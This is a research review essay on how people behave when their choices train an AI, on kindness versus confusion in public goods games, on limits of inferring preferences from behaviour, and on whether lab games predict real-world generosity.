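*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examines whether people think through the consequences of training an AI. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to play the responder, knowing that it would later respond to proposals from them or from other participants.

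Someone who wants only money and expects to make proposals to this AI would do best to accept every offer. Accepting $2 earns them $2 now and trains the AI to accept $2, which lets them keep $8 in a later session. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

The result is evidence against the idea that people refuse offers as an investment. But the design separates people who maximise their earnings from everyone else, which isn't quite the same as separating deliberate choices from intuitive ones. A person could think carefully and still decide that an AI should turn down unfair offers, including their own.

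The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 study about their motives. Kool told WashU that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

### Thirty choices by a person and one by an algorithm

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, asked whether people behave differently when their choices make up only a small part of the training data. Their participants were students in Frankfurt, who took part online in the summer of 2020. The experiment went as follows:

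1. Everyone completed five tedious number-search tasks to earn 1,200 points, at 100 points to the euro. This gave both members of each pair some claim to the money.
2. One member of the pair, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with the other. The "selfish" option always gave the dictator at least as much as the alternative. The amounts varied, so sometimes the dictator was better off than the receiver under both options, and sometimes worse off under both.
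3. A random forest learned from the choices. This is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by simple rules about the payoffs and is built from a random part of the data.
4. The algorithm faced a 31st pair of options. Each of its ten trees voted for one, and the option with more votes won.
5. Both players received the outcome of one of the 30 human choices, drawn at random, plus the outcome of the algorithm's choice.

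Klockmann and colleagues trained random forests on 24 of each dictator's choices, which predicted the other six with 84% accuracy. Always guessing "selfish" would have been right about 74% of the time.

All the dictators knew in advance that they were training an algorithm. The groups differed in how much of the training data each dictator supplied and whom the algorithm would decide for. In one group, each dictator supplied all the data for an algorithm that decided for their own pair. In another, half the data came from a dictator in an earlier session, whose pair also received a payment based on the algorithm's choice. In a third, 99 earlier dictators supplied 99% of the data. In the last group, each dictator supplied all the data for an algorithm that decided for a different pair, and someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for their own.

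The table shows how often each group chose selfishly, first in all 30 games and then only in those where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver. The last two columns are explained below.

| Dictator's share of the data | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.082 | 0.394 |
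| All, for another pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.054 | 0.382 |
| Half | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.047 | 0.246 |
| 1% | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.050 | 0.253 |

Where interests conflicted, generous choices fell from 34% among dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair to 20% among those who supplied 1% (p = 0.019). Supplying half had practically the same effect as supplying 1%. If people felt responsible in proportion to their share of the data, the half group would have fallen in between, so having one other contributor seems to be enough of an excuse to be less generous.

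The groups are small, and when Klockmann and colleagues control for age, gender, field of study and semester, the differences remain significant only at the 10% level. The version published in the *European Economic Review*, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), also concludes that diluting responsibility weakens the social preferences people reveal.

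### The weights inferred from those choices

To turn the choices into social preferences, Klockmann and colleagues fitted a model in which the dictator's utility is

u = (1 − αs − βr)π_D + (αs + βr)π_R

Here π_D is the dictator's payoff and π_R is the receiver's. The switch s is 1 if the receiver gets more than the dictator, r is 1 if the dictator gets more, and each is 0 otherwise. So α is the weight on the receiver's payoff when the dictator gets less, and β is the weight when the dictator gets more. A negative α means envy. The model allows for mistakes in the same way as the maximum entropy method.

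A dictator who is ahead, and stays ahead, will give up €1 if the receiver gains at least (1 − β)/β euros. Dictators who supplied all the data for their own pair had a β of 0.394, so the receiver would have to gain at least €1.54. Those who supplied 1% of the data had a β of 0.253, which raises the minimum gain to €2.95.

For a person who is ahead, the altruism weight w used earlier equals β / (1 − β). It is 0.65 for the first of these groups and 0.34 for the second, so telling people that 99 others also supplied data nearly halves the estimate. For the group that supplied half the data, w is 0.33. In the public goods game from the first section, contributing requires a w above one third. An agent with a weight of 0.65 would contribute everything, while agents trained on the other two groups would have weights almost exactly at the threshold.

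The formula has no term for how responsible the dictator feels. Klockmann and colleagues left it out on purpose to see how a change in responsibility alters the estimates. A developer who used the same formula to set an agent's values would treat the estimates as a measure of how much people care about others.

### Responsibility or money?

Dictators who supply 1% of the data have less responsibility for what the algorithm does, but they also have almost no influence on their own payment from it. They might choose more selfishly in the 30 games to make up for that lost influence. The group that trained an algorithm for another pair helps to separate this explanation from reduced responsibility, because these dictators were fully responsible for the algorithm's choice and their own payment did not depend on it.

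They behaved much like the dictators who trained an algorithm for their own pair, so Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters and the payment doesn't. But the comparison is imprecise because the groups had only 30 and 34 people. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from about 8 percentage points fewer selfish choices to 9 points more, which almost includes the whole effect the experiment was designed to explain.

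A better comparison is between the dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair and those who supplied 1% of the training data. Neither group could noticeably affect its own payment from the algorithm, but only the first was fully responsible for a decision. The difference in selfish choices is 8.3 points, with an interval from about 1 to 16. This supports the responsibility explanation, although the effect could be quite small.

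The researchers also asked dictators in three of the groups to predict what the algorithm would choose in several situations. Those who expected it to choose more selfishly tended to be more selfish themselves. The link was clear among dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair but not among those who supplied 1%. The researchers suggest that the 1% group didn't need other people's selfishness as an excuse. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the two groups' slopes could be due to chance.

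### When the machine might harm its trainer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used the same 30 games and the same kind of algorithm to test whether reminding people that others will bear the consequences changes how they play. They told some dictators that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair of participants. This made no difference, and neither did giving the current pair a later payment that depended on what the future pair received.

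In one version, there was a 50% chance that the dictator and receiver would swap their payments from the future pair's outcome. Dictators then gave up money more often to increase the pair's total or make the outcome more equal. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fairer rules when they don't know which position they will occupy.

Part of this could be ordinary self-interest. In a simpler version, the swap applied to the algorithm's choice for the dictator's own pair. Suppose the algorithm copies the dictator. Each choice then counts once at face value and once with even odds of a swap, so a completely selfish dictator should maximise

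π_D + ½π_D + ½π_R = 1.5π_D + 0.5π_R

That is the same as an altruism weight of one third. Without information about the swap, a system would infer this weight for somebody who cares nothing for the receiver. Klockmann and colleagues report that the change under uncertain positions was larger than expected earnings can explain, so the dictators were not only protecting themselves. But warning dictators that their choices would affect strangers had no detectable effect unless they might end up on the losing side themselves.

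### Why the results differ

The two research programmes made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether training an AI makes people fairer. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who did not, and didn't tell participants how many others were contributing. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the training and varied how much of it came from each person. Knowing about the AI could make people fairer, and knowing that they are one contributor among many could reduce or remove that effect.

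In the dictator experiment, being the only trainer may have made people more generous than usual, and sharing the job may have returned them to normal. Klockmann and colleagues remark that the dictators who supplied all the training data had unusual preferences, because they put some positive weight on the receiver's money even when they had less than the receiver. The groups with less responsibility had the slight envy that is more common in such studies. Testing this explanation would require a group of dictators who know nothing about an algorithm, which neither of the Klockmann studies included.

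The games also differ. In the ultimatum game, a responder annoyed by a low offer can punish the proposer by refusing it, which cost less than a cent on average in the 2023 experiments. Generosity in the dictator game doesn't offer that satisfaction, and it cost more, in sessions that paid about €14 on average. No study seems to have varied both players' awareness that an AI would learn from them and their share of the data within one game, so we can't say which effect would be stronger.

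### Which condition is most like real data collection?

The 1% condition is the closest match to systems that learn from thousands or millions of people, though each person's share of the data in those systems is much smaller. Reducing a person's share from all of the data to half had about the same effect as reducing it to 1%, so reducing it further may not make people much more selfish. In the cooking game, each of the 110 Latino participants also supplied roughly 1% of their group's data, so if they had known they were training an agent, they would have been in much the same position as the 1% dictators.

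An assistant or recommendation feed that adapts to one user is closer to the condition where one person supplies all the training data. Treiman told the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* (in an article republished by GovTech) that she swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. This makes sense for a personal feed but would have almost no effect if the feed learned equally from everyone.

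Pooling can also magnify a small change. An algorithm that picks the option with the most votes doesn't reproduce the proportions in its data. If dilution raises the share of people who choose selfishly from 45% to 55%, the algorithm switches from always choosing generously to always choosing selfishly. The shift of 14 percentage points in the Frankfurt experiment would be enough to reverse the algorithm's choice wherever opinion was fairly evenly divided.

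People may also want to teach the AI to behave badly. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and users were drawn to it because they knew it was learning from them. In 16 hours they taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

### Distortion or instruction?

If the purpose is to predict what people will do, any change in their behavior caused by knowing they are training an AI is a distortion. Treiman gives the example of drivers who know they are teaching a self-driving car and so drive more carefully than usual. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned to expect everyone to stop could be dangerous.

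How people play when they know an AI will learn from them could be better evidence for choosing the AI's goals than how they ordinarily play. A person who accepts $2 because it is better than nothing may still think that an AI shouldn't make such offers, and refusing is the only way the game lets them object. People also refused when only strangers would meet the AI, which supports this reading.

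Other findings fit less well with the idea that people were trying to instruct the AI. They kept playing the same way days later, when the AI had stopped learning and instructing it no longer had a purpose. They also didn't know how the AI would use their answers, so they could hardly have worked out what a refusal would teach it. At most they were expressing a general wish for fairness.

The shift toward selfishness is even harder to defend as an instruction to the AI. Dictators who supplied only 1% of the training data had less reason to feel responsible for the algorithm, but no reason to think it should be more selfish than one trained by a single person. If a developer has to choose between the two sets of data, the choices of people who felt responsible seem the better guide to what people would want an AI to do. Klockmann and colleagues go further and recommend building in explicit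 ethical rules instead of relying on pooled choices.

Asking people whether they like the result may not be enough to judge it. On a scale from 1 to 5, dictators gave the algorithm's choice an average of 4.0 for satisfaction and 4.2 for how well it matched their preferences. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so those who had trained it more selfishly were about as content as the rest. But a selfish algorithm paid dictators more, so the receivers' opinion would have been more informative.

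Another problem with all of these experiments is that each choice both paid the player and trained the machine. Even dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair could earn money from their 30 training choices, so their selfish choices don't show that they wanted the other pair's algorithm to be selfish. Researchers could separate the two effects by having people make one set of choices for money and another that only trains the AI. But the second set would cost players nothing, so the worry about imaginary money would apply again.

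## Kindness, expectation and confusion in cooperation games

In the experiments on training an AI, researchers mostly assumed that players knew what each choice would pay them. That is reasonable in a dictator game, where anyone can see that giving away a pound leaves them with a pound less. The payoffs in a public goods game are harder to work out, and economists have argued for decades about how many contributors understand them.

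A player may contribute for at least three reasons. They may care about the others in the group. They may expect the others to contribute and want to do their part, or hope to encourage more contributions in later rounds. Or they may misunderstand the payoffs and think that contributing will earn them more.

### What a selfish player should do

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) used a game for four players with 20 tokens each. Every token put in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. The table shows one player's earnings in a single round.

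| Own contribution | Others give 0 each | Others give 10 each | Others give 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute, whatever the others do. A selfish player who understands this gives nothing in a one-round game, even if they expect everybody else to give everything. Expecting others to contribute therefore gives a player a reason to contribute only if they want to reciprocate, are thinking about later rounds, or wrongly believe that matching the others will earn them more.

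Nobody can contribute less than zero, so a selfish player's mistakes always look like generosity. *Children's Altruism*, a study of young players, states that "any mistakes will be counted as altruism".

### Removing the reasons for kindness

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to remove the reasons for kindness and count the contributions that remained. He had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. A third played the usual game. Another third were paid by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Their best strategy was still to keep everything, but contributions could no longer benefit the group as a whole. The rest saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

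| Condition | Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 10 | Players contributing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual game | 44% | 56% | 27% | 72% |
| Shown their rank | 23% | 46% | 9% | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 13% | 33% | 5% | 26% |

Andreoni attributed contributions to confusion when players were paid by rank. More players contributed when they saw their rank but were not paid by it, and he attributed this increase to kindness. The remaining difference between this version and the usual game could be due to either kindness or confusion. On average, he estimated that confusion accounted for 33–57% of all decisions to contribute.

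That range is based on how many people gave anything. If we count tokens instead, confusion could account for 28% to 77% of contributions, because just showing people their rank removed nearly half of the giving.

Confusion explained 81% of decisions to contribute in the first round but only 14% in the last. Kindness became more common until about the sixth round and then declined. Andreoni suggested that people who worked out the payoffs tried to cooperate for a while and gave up when others didn't, which he called "frustrated attempts at kindness". His method can count kindness as confusion. One student who was paid by rank kept everything for the first five rounds, then gave it all away to "give others a chance".

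### Playing with computers

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 20 students play in groups of four people and 32 others each play with three computers. Those 32 knew that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and saw the total before choosing their own. Their contributions couldn't help any other participant, so Houser and Kurzban attributed them to confusion.

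People contributed 28.6% of their tokens when playing with computers and 52.8% when playing with people, which suggests that confusion was responsible for 54% of contributions in games with people. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers and from 62% to 51% with people. If contributions in games with computers reflect only confusion, then falling confusion explains the whole decline, and contributions for social reasons rose from 16% of tokens to 37%.

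Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that people might contribute to a pot shared with computers to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they don't believe the instructions, which would overstate confusion. Telling players the computers' total may also have made the payoffs clearer than usual, which would understate confusion in the ordinary game. The study had only five groups of people, and their contributions fell unusually little.

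In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2008), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber withheld the information players needed to understand the game, to keep them confused. Learning by these confused players accounted for 41% of the change in contributions seen in the standard game. The researchers treat this as a lower bound and Houser and Kurzban's 100% as the upper bound. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), the same team concluded that confusion and learning can't fully explain cooperation or its decline.

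### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher and Gächter think contributions decline because of what people want, not because they learn the payoffs. They tested 140 students in Zurich, starting only after everyone had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs. Each student then stated how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. These answers could determine their earnings.

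The researchers classed 55% of the students as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. Another 12% did so only up to a point, 23% never gave anything, and 10% fitted no category.

The same students also played ten ordinary rounds with changing partners and were paid for predicting the others' contributions accurately. They usually gave less than they expected the others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that this partial matching is enough to make cooperation decline. Suppose everybody gives 80% of what they expect from others and, after each round, moves their expectation halfway towards what the others gave. If they start by expecting 10 tokens, they give 8 in the first round, 7.2 in the second and about 3 in the tenth. This decline doesn't require anyone to become less kind, learn anything about the payoffs or free ride.

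A fixed altruism weight, w, on other players' payoffs relative to one's own can't describe a conditional cooperator. Each token contributed costs the giver 0.6 tokens and brings the other three players a total of 1.2, so contributing requires a w above one half. A conditional cooperator who gives everything to generous partners and nothing to selfish ones would need a w above one half with generous partners and below one half with selfish ones. A system trained on early rounds would also learn a higher w than one trained on the same people's late rounds.

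### The case for confusion

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people still cooperated conditionally when their partners were computers, and fell into the same types as with human partners. If conditional cooperation came from a sense of fairness, it should have disappeared. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of players in such experiments still look like conditional cooperators after answering control questions. The conditional cooperators are also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

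*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) compared how 845 people responded to human and computer partners. It found that 76% cooperated conditionally with people and 69% did so with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

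Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, still used human partners but varied what 616 students saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points a round when players saw only their own earnings, and by 1.9 points when they saw only what others had given. The 1.9-point decline wasn't significantly faster than the decline among players who saw nothing.

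Showing players their earnings as well as information about contributions also sped up the decline, although anyone who understood the game could already have calculated their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that players learned from their earnings that contributing loses money. Players who had seen their earnings also improved most in a later round with computers. Another possible explanation for the faster decline, that a reminder of their earnings made people care more about money, wouldn't account for this improvement.

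Before the main game, 82% of these students contributed when their partners were computers, and they gave 41% of their tokens on average. Contributions in the first round with people were only slightly higher, at about 47%. Afterwards, only 25% correctly said that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, while 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

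Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, looked for signs that players learn from their payoffs in 237 published games. As *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* explains, players' own contributions have less visible effect on their earnings when the group is large or each token in the pot pays more. This should slow learning, and contributions did decline more slowly in those games.

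### Replies from the defenders

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, blame poor instruction for much of the confusion in earlier studies. They required participants to answer every quiz question correctly before playing, and only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another then misunderstood the game. Participants still contributed when their partners were computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to social norms.

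Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of the participants in the second study failed a question about whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give. Wang and colleagues had asked a different question, about how much to contribute for the highest personal gain if the others had given 30 units. The correct answers are "no" and "zero", but a person could know that zero is best in one case without realising that it is always best.

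Strømland and colleagues add that some players may think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 participants, in which about 40% failed a question similar to the one Wang and colleagues used, after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues can't show that their quiz reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with an easier quiz.

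In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for new experiments but doesn't help with existing recordings. Asking players whether they understood doesn't reliably identify confusion either. Only 2.8% of participants in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reported not fully understanding the task, and excluding them didn't change the results, but people who misunderstand a game often don't know it.

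The newest work in the dispute, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), uses a method related to the cooking study's IRL to analyse 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players. Earlier classifications had put between 18.5% and 32% of players in groups such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues assumed that players can switch between intending to cooperate and intending to defect. They found that 21.4% switched often, and interpreted these "Switchers" as people exploring both strategies.

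Switchers had an estimated 39–48% chance of switching in any round, close to a coin toss, and hardly responded to what others gave. The proportion of Switchers fell from 41% in seven-round games to zero in 30-round games, which could mean that people stop exploring or that confused people learn how the game works. The model used only the contributions, so its results fit either explanation.

### How random choices become an altruism weight

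Suppose nobody in the 20-token game cares about anyone else, but 30% of the players choose an amount to give at random while the other 70% keep everything. The random players give 10 tokens on average, so the group average is 3 tokens, or 15% of the money.

A modeller who doesn't know this might fit the altruism-weight model with the noisy choice rule from the cooking study, which makes better options exponentially more likely. Each extra token changes the value of a contribution by −0.6 + 1.2w, so it multiplies the probability by e^(−0.6 + 1.2w). An average of 3 tokens requires a multiplier of about 0.753, so −0.6 + 1.2w is about −0.283 and the estimated w is 0.26. An agent with this weight would give up £1 whenever a stranger gained more than about £3.80, although the players it learned from had shown no concern for anyone.

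Fitting each person separately doesn't solve the problem, because the most careless players then appear to be the most generous. A player who chooses at random is equally likely to choose any amount, so an extra token must leave the value unchanged, which requires a w of exactly one half.

The estimate also depends on how precisely the modeller thinks people pursue their goals. The modeller can represent this precision as a number that multiplies every value before the program calculates the probabilities. A higher number means fewer mistakes.

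| Assumed precision | Estimated w |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.45 |

All four rows predict exactly the same choices, so the recordings can't show which is right. A selfish player who makes many mistakes makes the same choices as a fairly generous one who makes few.

The model predicts that about 25% of people will give nothing, but 71% actually do. A careful modeller would notice this and could try a model with two groups, one random and one selfish. Real players rarely divide so neatly, though, and the modeller would still have to assume that erratic players are confused rather than exploring, for example.

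The cooking study has a similar ambiguity. Players took 16% of their onions to the bridge, but we would see the same figure if they chose at random between bridge and pot about a third of the time and otherwise always cooked. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, because people shared more after a partner had helped them. However, the agents learned only from the round before the partner helped.

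### Why more recordings don't solve the problem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this result. It describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. A player who keeps all 20 tokens could be a competent egoist, an altruist who always does the opposite of what would achieve their goals, or someone with no goals who keeps tokens out of habit.

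Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the silly ones, because some of them are among the simplest. For any sensible account of a person's goals and biases, there is another of about the same complexity with the goals reversed. This part of their argument is less formal than the rest, since the complexity of an explanation depends on the language used to write it.

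More recordings don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching players in several groups, as Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend, resolves a different ambiguity. One of their methods avoids assuming a fixed level of rationality, but it still needs a prior belief about how close people's behaviour is to optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Some are hardly controversial, since few people would say that someone who keeps all their tokens was trying to be generous and failed. Economists disagree about others. Houser and Kurzban assume that nobody has a social reason to contribute when playing with computers, so they count those contributions as confusion. Wang and colleagues think social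 norms still apply, so they count similar contributions as a social preference.

### Mistakes that lean one way

The noisy choice rule treats mistakes as random, but difficulty can also push choices in a particular direction. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, had 300 people choose repeatedly between taking one amount for themselves and giving another amount to someone else. For some of them, he showed each amount as a sum they had to add up. These people responded less to changes in the amounts and gave significantly more often.

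Witzig then showed everyone the same numbers without mentioning another person, and asked which of two was larger. The sums had a similar effect, so much of the extra giving probably came from how people perceived the numbers. In his model, people who are unsure of the amounts rely partly on a default expectation, which here seems to be that the other person's amount is larger.

A hypothetical person with a w of 0.5 can keep €12 or give someone else €20. Giving is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, so they should keep the €12. But suppose they can't judge the amounts well and expect the other person's amount to be three times their own. If their impression falls halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between this expectation and the true ratio, €20 seems like about €27. Giving then seems worth about 13.4, so they give. A modeller who uses the true amounts will infer a w of at least 0.6.

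Witzig concludes that estimates of social preferences are likely to be biased when they ignore this kind of noise. The bias could make people look more generous or more selfish, depending on the default expectation. A developer therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every altruism weight.

### Data that help to separate the causes

The random players in the made-up group would also give 10 tokens to computer partners, so rounds with computers would identify them. The modeller could then subtract these contributions before estimating w. This works only if people are equally confused in both settings and have no other reason to give when playing with computers. Witzig's number comparison is a similar check for choices between two payments, since it uses the same figures with nobody to help.

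Comprehension checks help identify players whose choices may not reflect their goals, but who fails depends heavily on the question asked. Excluding everyone who failed Burton-Chellew and Guérin's question would remove three-quarters of their participants, and those who remained might differ from the rest in other ways besides understanding the game. Researchers forecasting behavior should keep the confused players if the people in the forecast will be just as confused, but a developer choosing an agent's goals has good reason to leave out those players' mistakes.

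Asking players what they expect others to give helps separate kindness from expectation. A player who gives 10 tokens expecting the others to give 10 may be matching them, while one who gives 10 expecting the others to give nothing is probably more altruistic or more confused. But asking can also change how much players give. Burton-Chellew and Guérin chose not to ask because the question might prompt people to match others' contributions when they otherwise wouldn't have thought about them.

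Researchers can also vary how much each token in the pot pays. Someone who chooses at random will give the same average amount at every rate, while an altruist should give more when others gain more. Andreoni notes that people generally contribute more at higher rates, which is hard to explain if contributions are purely random.

The cooking-game recordings include none of these comparisons.

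## Whether games predict which people give and help

People's choices in games can be noisy and still show who is more generous. In the summer of 2012, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether such choices do show this, using 363 volunteers at the London School of Economics, mostly current and former students.

### Seven games and an unexpected request

Each volunteer came to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving blood or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day they played seven games, once each, with £10 at stake. Everyone acted as a dictator, an ultimatum-game responder, a trust-game receiver and a member of a public goods group. Half also made ultimatum offers and sent money in the trust game, and the other half responded to those offers and transfers. This gave the researchers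 eight kinds of decision to compare with behaviour outside the laboratory.

On the third day the volunteers did a task unrelated to generosity, choosing between consumer products, and collected £30 for the week. The experimenters paid everyone in the same mix of notes and coins, so nobody lacked change, and let people leave about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant approached each person with one of five requests.

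| Request | People asked | Helped or gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two large but light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a charity for children in developing countries | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Pairing each of the eight lab decisions with each of the five field requests gives 40 correlations. Only one was statistically significant, a correlation of 0.54 between the amount people sent in the trust game and the amount they gave to the children's charity. The 2015 working paper reports one significant correlation out of 48 because it adds a column that pools the three appeals for money. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published article, reports one out of 40, and none after correcting for the number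 of tests.

The other correlations show no clear pattern. More generous dictators gave somewhat less to the children's charity (−0.25) and somewhat more to the environmental one (0.20), but either result could be due to chance. The games predicted the good deeds people had reported on the first day slightly better. Those reports correlated 0.20 with dictators' gifts, 0.20 with the amount that receivers returned from a fixed transfer, and 0.14 with contributions to the pot.

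### How much the null result shows

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also pooled earlier studies of this kind. They found an average correlation of 0.14 between behavior in the lab and in the field, and 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023).

A correlation of 0.14 means that one measure explains about 2% of the variance in the other (0.14 squared). If giving in the game and giving outside it both followed bell curves, the more generous of two players in the game would also be the more generous outside it about 54% of the time. A developer who used a dictator game to decide how generous each customer's AI assistant should be would do little better than chance.

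An experiment with 50 people will usually miss such a weak link. The figures below are rough calculations from the published group sizes and don't appear in the study. If the true correlation is 0.14, a standard test on 50 people detects it about one time in six. For the decisions that only half the volunteers made, the chance is closer to one in ten. Detecting it four times out of five would require about 400 people for a single request.

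So the 39 non-significant correlations don't show that the games predict nothing, and the one significant correlation isn't good evidence that they predict something. If there were no link at all, 40 tests would still produce two false positives on average, and 48 tests would produce 2.4. If every true correlation were 0.14, five or six of the 40 should have been significant. The observed count is closer to what chance alone would produce, but the tests reuse the same people, so the count could easily have come out low even if the correlations were real.

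The sizes of the correlations are more informative than the count. The 40 in the working paper average 0.06, with 24 above zero and 15 below. For dictators' gifts, the best evidence comes from combining the three appeals for money, because they involved 180 people. The combined correlation is −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.09, which excludes 0.14. Pooling the appeals blurs the comparison a little, since the three causes attracted different amounts.

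The requests for help were less informative. Only six of the 50 people refused to carry the boxes, so the correlations for that request depend on how those six happened to play.

### Studies that found a link

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list 27 earlier studies in the working paper. Eight found a clear correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside it, five found none, and fourteen found a correlation for some measures but not for others.

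One of the best comparisons comes from the University of Zurich, where students decide every semester whether to add a donation to their fees. They can tick boxes on a form at home to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund that offers cheap loans to students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. For *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, Benz and Meier (2008) ran donation experiments in lectures and compared the results with each student's donations over the four semesters before the experiments and the four after. The students didn't know the two would be compared.

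In one experiment, 99 students received 12 francs and chose how much to give to the same two funds. Their gifts correlated 0.28 with their earlier donations and 0.40 with their later ones. In the other, 83 students received 18 francs and could give to two Swiss charities whose names they didn't yet know. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, so gifts to different recipients also correlated with donations to the funds.

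The experiment was better at ranking students than at predicting how much they would give. Students who had never donated through the form gave 8 of their 12 francs in the lecture, while those who had always donated gave 10.5. A model fitted to the lecture data would rank the two groups correctly but predict large gifts from people who had given nothing outside the experiment for two years. Some of the difference arises because the form allows only fixed amounts. The group that had never donated was also small, at about 11 of the 99 students.

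In Stoop's envelope experiment, discussed earlier under scrutiny, people gave about as much on average outside the laboratory as inside it. But different people took part in each setting, so the experiment can't show whether those who were generous in one would also be generous in the other.

Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, observed people who had no reason to think anyone was watching. After a double-blind dictator game, they waited four to five weeks in one study and two years in the other, then sent each player a letter that seemed to have been misdelivered. It contained €10 or 20 Swiss francs, the same sum as in the game. In both studies, people who had given something in the game returned the letter more often than those who had given nothing. A link that lasts two years is impressive, but the studies had only 27 and 75 participants,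 and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez class the relationship as weak. Returning somebody's money also depends on honesty, which a dictator game doesn't test.

Two other positive studies looked at people who weren't students. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, studied 114 lakeside fishermen in north-eastern Brazil who lived mainly off waters open to everyone. Catching very young animals there reduces the future catch for the whole community. Fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game used shrimp traps with larger holes and nets with a wider mesh, which let small animals escape. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel studied 190 people in a low-income African-American neighbourhood of Dallas and found that those who contributed more in a public goods game also gave more to three local charities.

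The null result of Voors and colleagues deserves at least as much weight as any of these. They studied 453 villagers in Sierra Leone and found no relation between how people played a public goods game and a measure of their contributions to a village project fund. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.14 about 85% of the time.

A game can also predict one part of a behaviour but not another. Carpenter and Myers compared volunteer firefighters in Vermont with neighbours who hadn't volunteered. Play in dictator games was related to who had joined and to how many hours of training the volunteers reported, but not to how often records showed them responding to calls. Karlan found that, among 864 members of village banks in Peru, people who returned more in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans, but contributions in a public goods game didn't predict repayment.

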